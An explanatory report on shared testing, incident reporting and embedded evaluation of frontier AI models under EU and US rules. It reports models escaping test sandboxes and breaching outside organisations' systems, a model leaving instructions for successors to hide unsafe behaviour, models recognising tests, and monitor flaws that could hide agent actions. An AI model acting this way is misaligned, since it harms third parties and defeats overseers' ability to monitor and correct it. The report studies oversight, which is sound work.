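# Shared testing, incident reporting and joint research on large-scale risks from AI models

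## What is systemic risk from AI models, and why manage it together?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that other organisations can build into their products. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. A few companies train the most capable current models, known as frontier models. Many more businesses, public bodies and individuals use them, often through software that somebody else wrote. A flaw in one frontier model can therefore show up in many products at once, and a dangerous ability can be available to anyone with an account. European Union law uses the term systemic risk for large-scale harm of this kind.

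No developer has enough information to manage such a risk alone, so the responses to it involve several parties. Government institutes and independent specialists test models, sometimes jointly. Developers report incidents to an authority, and in some cases near-misses, which are events that could have become incidents. Companies and governments also warn one another and jointly fund safety research. These arrangements are still limited. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

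### The actors

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act. A developer, which the Act calls a "provider", is an organisation that trains a model, or has one trained, and releases it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or service without having trained the underlying model; private, non-professional use does not count. If a bank answers customers' questions with a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is the model's developer and the bank is a deployer. If a software firm built the chatbot and sold it to the bank, EU law calls that firm a downstream provider.

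A downstream modifier changes the model itself, for example by training it on more data. This can legally make the modifier a developer, though it rarely does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines sets the threshold at a modification that uses one-third as much computation as training the original model. Above that threshold, the modifier has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

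An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for developers from July 2025, uses a stricter definition. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues count an evaluator as "independent external" only if it does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management and the developer has no control over its conclusions.

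### What makes a risk systemic

Under the Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model. A recruitment tool that runs on a small model and rejects qualified women does damage, but it falls outside this definition. Other parts of EU law deal with it.

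The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that figure. A developer may contest the presumption. The wording is odd because it measures capabilities against the current frontier. Under a literal reading, a model that could help somebody make a pathogen would stop having "high-impact capabilities" once better models overtook it, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

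Samwald and colleagues list four risks that every developer following the Code's safety chapter must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: a model makes it much easier for a malicious person to develop, obtain or use such a weapon, or makes the damage much greater.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
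- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Harmful manipulation: a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Developers must also look for other risks, for example to privacy or to democratic processes. The Code also lists features that tend to make a risk worse. The risk can materialise faster than anyone can respond, trigger other risks, or be impossible to reverse. These features are a reason to act together, because a company that can learn only from its own accidents may learn too late.

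The evidence for these risks is uneven. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh judge that criminal misuse, damage to the reliability of information, and threats to critical systems have already caused tangible harm. They find that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe, such as losing control of a highly autonomous system, remain poorly understood. The argument for collective management therefore rests on both past harms and possible events that nobody has yet seen, which would be very harmful even if they happened only once.

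### Three reasons to act collectively

Much of the harm from a frontier model falls on people outside the company that built it, which economists call an externality. In the summer of 2026, safety testing itself harmed organisations that had no say in how OpenAI and Anthropic ran their tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment for cybersecurity tests, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then acknowledged three incidents of its own, in which Claude entered the systems of three organisations without authorisation after Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, misconfigured an environment.

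A developer in this position pays for its own repairs and suffers some embarrassment, but it has weak reasons to count other people's losses in full. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) cited assessments of frontier companies in which acceptable levels of risk were almost universally undefined, leaving each company with wide discretion over how much risk to impose on society. CSET was describing practice before the Code took effect, and it may have improved since. Liability, which makes whoever causes the damage pay for it, is only a partial alternative to cooperation. It would help with harms on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, but it works less well for a harm larger than the company's entire assets, because the company cannot pay, and it does nothing to help the next developer avoid the same mistake.

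The developer also knows far more than anyone else about its own model, because it has the training data, the internal test results and the records of what the model did inside the company. Outsiders mostly see the finished product. In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

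The regulator's experience supports the letter. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision) are doing. So the developer may know more than anyone else and still know too little. The organisation that the agent attacked may have the missing information, or a rival may have it from seeing its own model do something similar.

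The last reason is that safety knowledge benefits competitors who did not pay for it. Suppose a testing programme costs €3 million and would save each of five developers €1 million in losses. The programme would save the industry €5 million, but no developer would fund it alone, because it would spend €3 million to save €1 million. If all five split the cost equally, each pays €0.6 million and comes out ahead. But any one of them would do even better by not contributing while the other four pay €0.75 million each. An agreement or a legal duty can require every developer to pay its share.

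The free-rider argument implies that developers will do some safety work, but too little. They do publish safety research voluntarily, presumably because it attracts staff, reassures customers and earns goodwill with regulators. They are most likely to neglect work that brings none of these benefits, such as a slow test for a flaw that would embarrass the company if found.

### How much pooling gains: an example

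The benefit of pooling depends on how different the participants' tests are, and a simple calculation makes this visible. Imagine that the models of five developers share a flaw, say a form of words that gets past the safeguards on all of them. Each developer tests its own model and has a 20% chance of finding the flaw. (The figure is an assumption for easy arithmetic.) Each therefore misses it with probability 0.8. If the tests are independent of one another, the chance that all five miss it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance that at least one finds it is

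1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

This 67% is the same whether or not the developers share their findings, but sharing changes how many of them can fix the problem. If they keep their findings to themselves, each developer has only its own 20% chance of knowing about the flaw. On average one of the five knows, and the chance that all five know is 0.2^5, about three in ten thousand. If they share findings, that chance rises to 67%.

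The calculation assumes that tests are independent, but real tests overlap because developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and run many of the same public benchmarks. The table keeps each developer's own chance at 20% and varies only the overlap.

| How the five tests relate to each other | Chance that the pool finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| All five are independent | 67% |
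| The five amount to only three different tests | 49% |
| All five share a blind spot that hides half of all flaws | 46% |
| All five are identical | 20% |

In the bottom row, pooling does not raise the chance of discovery, because if one developer misses the flaw, so do the others. The blind-spot row is probably the closest to practice. In that row, no test in use can detect half of all flaws, and each developer has a 40% chance of finding a detectable flaw, so the average across all flaws is still 20%. The pool's chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5), or 46%. Adding developers who run the same kind of test would bring it closer to 50% but never above. Adding a single evaluator with a different method could raise the pool's chance more than adding ten developers who use the usual one.

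This creates a tension in the European rules. The Act asks developers to use standardised protocols, and Samwald and colleagues commend sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure because it saves effort. Common tests also make results comparable, but they move the five developers down the table. Sharing results doesn't have this drawback, as long as each participant keeps testing in its own way.

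Pooling also increases false alarms. If five independent developers each have a 5% chance of reporting a flaw that does not exist, the chance of at least one false report is about 23%. Someone has to check the reports before everyone acts on them, which also costs money.

### The laws and agreements

The EU AI Act, which is binding law in every member state, covers general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55. Articles 51 and 52 set out which models carry systemic risk and how developers notify the Commission. Articles 53 and 54 contain duties such as keeping technical documentation and having a representative in the EU. Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these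 models; and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the available enforcement measures. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply. According to KultureGeek, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

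The Code of Practice shows developers one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must satisfy the Commission by other means. Fines apply to breaches of the Act, not the Code itself. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

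Signing the Code makes it easier for developers to show that they comply with the Act, but the Commission can still find a breach. The Code's statement of objectives says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET wrote that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply, but *Article 55* reserves that presumption for developers who follow a harmonised European standard.

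In the United States, individual states have written the binding rules. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a measure for frontier developers, SB 315.

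The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement at the federal level. Technology executives signed it on the day of a White House summit, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord took effect on signature, and a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

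Its title reflects a change of official vocabulary. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The order's text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, reports and policy documents, but does not change statutes or earlier documents. The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so a federal document about "super intelligence" is about AI in the ordinary sense. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" differently, for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at everything.

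### What the Commission has enforced so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, and had imposed no fines by early December. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as the end of the grace period. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

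The agent incidents then prompted the Commission to send OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. ECO dates these to early November, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission approached both firms in October. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk reports that it also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November.

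A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though some of the press had called this an investigation as early as October. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Virkkunen had said in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that investigations may follow.

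Any such case would face a dispute about whether the Act applies, because the incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) noted this dispute in *'AI must remain under human direction'* when the Commission's inquiries became public. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model still under test. However, *Article 55* requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

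In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official took a middle position, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The position makes practical sense, since an outsider suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. It fits the legal text less well, because the text applies the rules according to whether a company has placed the model on the market and contains no rule about escapes. The Commission's case would be stronger if the models involved, or earlier versions of them, were already on sale in the EU, because the developer would already have had Article 55 duties for those models.

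## How do outside evaluators test a developer's models, and what may they publish?

Developers used to give outside testers a nearly finished model, typically shortly before launch, and the testers would send back their results. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do more of this work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion. By the end of 2026, though, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators work on their premises.

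An evaluator's access determines what it can find out. How much of that reaches the public depends on the evaluator's contract with the developer.

### What each level of access can answer

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator gives the model questions and tasks through an ordinary customer account and doesn't need the developer's permission. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has tested several Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen without their makers' help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists these tests as "No company involvement" and most of METR's tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models as "Partnership".

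Testing a released model shows what the product will do for an ordinary user, including a malicious one, and other researchers can repeat the test. But if the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. The difference matters once someone finds a way around the refusal. Testers can try to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. Tests of a released model also come too late to affect its release.

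A developer can help evaluators tell whether a model refused a dangerous task or was unable to do it by giving them access to a version without safeguards. This version is often called a "helpful-only" model because it complies with nearly every request. If it completes 60 of 100 dangerous tasks and the protected version completes 3, the evaluator knows that the model has the ability and that the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards. If the unprotected version also completes only 3, a leak of the model or a prompt that bypasses the safeguards matters much less.

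Developers often give outside evaluators access to models before launch. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams tested for scheming and deception, and examined how the model handled long autonomous tasks, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work.

Testing a model without its safeguards doesn't show how it will behave in real use, because models sometimes recognise a test, and the effect on their behaviour is hard to predict. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study by the company's researchers of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than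 for estimating how often any one of them would misbehave.

Access to the training process helps evaluators work out where a behaviour came from. An evaluator with a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, can find out roughly when a behaviour first appeared. Training data and records of what the developer rewarded can then suggest a cause. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, says in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, only the training data and logs can establish whether the developer trained it to do well on that test.

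OpenAI has found behaviour of this kind in its own training runs. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If later training had removed the visible instructions, an outsider with only the final model might never have learned of them.

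To learn how a company uses its models once they work, an evaluator has to examine the company itself, because training records don't show this. The industry calls such an examination an embedded assessment. Apollo argues that testing the final model is not enough, partly because models can recognise a test. Some of the most serious risks may also arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, for instance if the model sabotages the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on procedures, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond to alarms. An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop can read the monitoring code, search the logs and ask the engineers.

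Even with this level of access, a search that finds nothing can't prove that there was nothing to find, and there is usually more material than a small team can read. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

### The duty in the Code of Practice

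Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who follow the Code of Practice to have both their own staff and qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risk. This testing is part of the full risk assessment that a developer must complete at least before it places a model on the EU market. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

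In return, the developer must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, that includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data, and the model's raw chain of thought (the text it generates while working through a problem). Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most tests. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. This protects the test, because a developer that knew the questions could train the model to pass.

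The duty covers tests of the model, so it doesn't entitle anyone to work inside the company. Appendix 3.5 also gives evaluators no right to publish. The Code asks developers to publish summaries of their own model reports, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

A developer can avoid external testing in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which requires three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must not outscore the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, except by negligible amounts or through minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. And the developer must not know of any other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.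 The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model could be exempt from external tests for biological weapons but still need them for hacking.

A reference model has usually gone through the full assessment itself, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if no outsider tested it, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This second route is of little use for new frontier models, which score well above those of mid-2025, but it could cover smaller and cheaper ones. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the assessments it skipped.

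The developer itself decides whether a model qualifies. The Code calls for a wide safety margin to allow for uncertainty, but no outsider has to confirm the comparison before release. A developer that underestimates a new model's abilities could therefore skip the test that would have revealed them.

The other exemption applies when a developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. It may then go ahead without external tests, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. Small and medium-sized developers can ask the AI Office for help.

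This exemption is reasonable if there are too few evaluators, but it also gives developers a way to avoid outside evaluation. Appendix 3.5 requires them to provide adequate access and time, but it does not cover publication. A developer could in principle insist on a strict confidentiality agreement, lose the best evaluators as a result, and report that its search had failed. The AI Office would have to check the terms the developer offered as well as how long its call for evaluators was open.

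### The embedded assessments of late 2026

The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn give evaluators more access than the Code does, and neither company was legally required to make them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September essay that AI companies bring in external evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

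Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because Anthropic chose METR and a bank can't choose its regulator.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the top tier, with access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic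 grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR needs no prior approval for its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The most detailed accounts of the terms are Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the excerpts from the companies' statements in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In the table, a dash marks a term missing from both these accounts and the press reports.

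| Arrangement | Team and duration | Access | Outside the access | Who chooses interviewees | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (top tier) | 6 people; duration — | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
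| Middle tier at Anthropic | — | More information than in the lowest tier | — | — | No approval needed; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | — | Review of one chapter of the August risk report | Anything beyond the narrow question | — | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people; 4 months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring records | Anything beyond the agreed claims, models and periods; items OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
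| METR at OpenAI | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Other training runs, in the first phase | — | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Team size —; 6 weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests and transcripts | Anything OpenAI declines on request | OpenAI approves them in advance | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can redact non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
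| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Internals of models during training runs | — | — | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI make the best comparison because the evaluator is the same. METR can look across the company at Anthropic, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mother Jones reported, that this scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

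Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will test at least one model that exists only inside the company, but it may publish results only about released models. Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, but they know almost nothing about internal ones. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is separate from the research teams but still part of OpenAI's own governance.

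Apollo accepted a different restriction, under which it can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team turned off a monitor for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and report what it found. If it couldn't access the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the account formally. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

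### How an assessment is framed: Apollo's four claims

Apollo is looking for what it calls subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, under human control. "Is the model safe?" is too vague a question to test, so OpenAI and Apollo divided the matter into four claims, whose wording Mowshowitz quotes. In plainer terms, they are:

1. OpenAI's training gave the models no reason to learn subversion.
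2. Demanding tests, including attacks by testers who play the adversary, do not provoke it.
3. No model has tried it while working inside OpenAI.
4. If a model did reason its way towards it, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

Apollo will try to disprove all four reassuring statements, and each requires different evidence. It needs the training data and the record of rewards to test the claim about training. That claim is false if the model earned more reward in episodes where it got round a monitor, even if the finished model never does so again. Apollo has to run strong adversarial tests on the model itself to test the claim about evaluations. For the claim about internal use, it needs logs of what OpenAI's models did while working for OpenAI's staff.

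The claim about detectability affects how much the others are worth. If OpenAI's logs show no attempts at subversion, the model may have made none, or the monitors may have missed them. Imagine that before looking at the logs, an assessor puts the chance that a model made an attempt at 10%. If the monitors catch 90% of attempts and never raise a false alarm, clean logs reduce that chance to

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%.

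If the monitors catch only 20%, the same clean logs reduce the probability only from 10% to (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90), or about 8.2%. All of these figures are invented. Apollo therefore can't interpret clean logs until it knows how good the monitors are.

Dividing the question this way also allows partial answers. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability, and each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. Readers will then be able to see, for example, that the second claim held up while the third remained open.

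The pilot's weakness is its scope. Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods, so a clean result on internal use would apply only to those. The scope may also be narrower than the November announcements suggested. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is right, the pilot can test the first claim only for that part of training, and it may not settle the other three.

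### The dispute over access and evidence

Critics of OpenAI's programme compare it with Altman's September promise. In an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell evaluators about things they didn't know to ask for and would be unlikely to discover on their own. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which seems likely to discourage the employees with the most uncomfortable things to say.

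Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until OpenAI fired him and two other safety staff. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has final approval over much of what the evaluators investigate and often approves the individual members of their teams. (The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily brought in credible evaluators, but thought the programme fell short of what Altman promised.

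OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The Accord sets a lower standard than Altman's promise because it doesn't require OpenAI to give assessors the access an employee has.

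The critics are right that OpenAI's assessors don't have employee-like access. Transluce itself wrote that its access "is not comparable" to that level. How much this matters depends on the task. Transluce can probably judge the quality of a set of alignment tests without reading anyone's messages, but Apollo can't say much about how models behaved across the company if it sees only selected records and speaks only to selected people.

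Developers also have good reason to worry about security. They fear that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to a rival, and each additional person with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another way to steal it. The Code addresses this risk by asking developers to run background checks on people who might gain access to an unreleased model's parameters. Vetting an evaluator's staff is therefore easy to defend, but it is harder to see why security would require a company to choose which of its own employees the evaluator may interview.

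Trade secrets are the harder problem, because the same fact can be commercially valuable and relevant to a model's risks. Details of how OpenAI rewards its models would interest any competitor, and are also the main evidence for or against Apollo's first claim. According to NDTV, disputes over such information were a key sticking point in the negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

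In response, evaluators insist on the right to publish the conditions of their work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted material. Readers can then tell whether an evaluator found nothing or was not allowed to look. But if evaluators cannot see a crucial record, disclosing the restriction still leaves the risk unknown. The right is also effective only if someone acts on the evaluator's complaint, and these agreements leave access decisions with the developers.

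### What evaluators have published so far

METR's earlier reviews show that an evaluator can publish an unfavourable verdict after seeing confidential material. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

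METR (2026) separately reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, reading the unredacted version and assessing the company's decisions about what to remove. Readers of the public version could therefore learn what an outsider who had read the missing passages thought of the cuts. This safeguard takes little effort, and other developers could adopt it without letting outsiders into their offices.

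For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought and other non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential information could appear in the public one. Competitors probably would not have joined the same exercise without this right of approval, but it also allowed each of them to hold back confidential facts that made it look bad.

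On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a summary of their embedded assessment at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each organisation had sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. A tester with only the released model would have had little chance of finding this flaw, because it was in the company's own systems. The flaw is also relevant to Apollo's third claim, because clean logs from before the repair are weaker evidence that nothing happened.

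OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose independently that it had done so. The November agreements improved on this by letting Apollo and Transluce tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitors, in which METR could check the repairs.

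## What happens when governments or rival developers test models together?

In joint testing, several institutes or companies test the same models and compare methods and results, usually with little more access than a paying customer has. Governments have done this through an international network since 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. By contrast, the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI each put one evaluator inside one company, under different contract terms, so their findings will be hard to compare.

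### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Each takes part through a public body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the European Commission's AI Office. The members aim to agree on how to test advanced AI, so that one country can use another's results. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed the new name and a new mandate in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK became the network's coordinator.

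Membership gives the institutes no power over developers. The AI Office can demand access to a model, but only under the EU's AI Act and only for the EU market. UK AISI relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI for testing before release, which the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) described as a first for a major model.

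The Network ran its first joint exercise in November 2024 and its second in February 2025. Both were meant to improve testing methods, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says the earlier work showed that small changes in method can have a large effect on results. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and six other members took part.

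### The third exercise: fraud and leaked data

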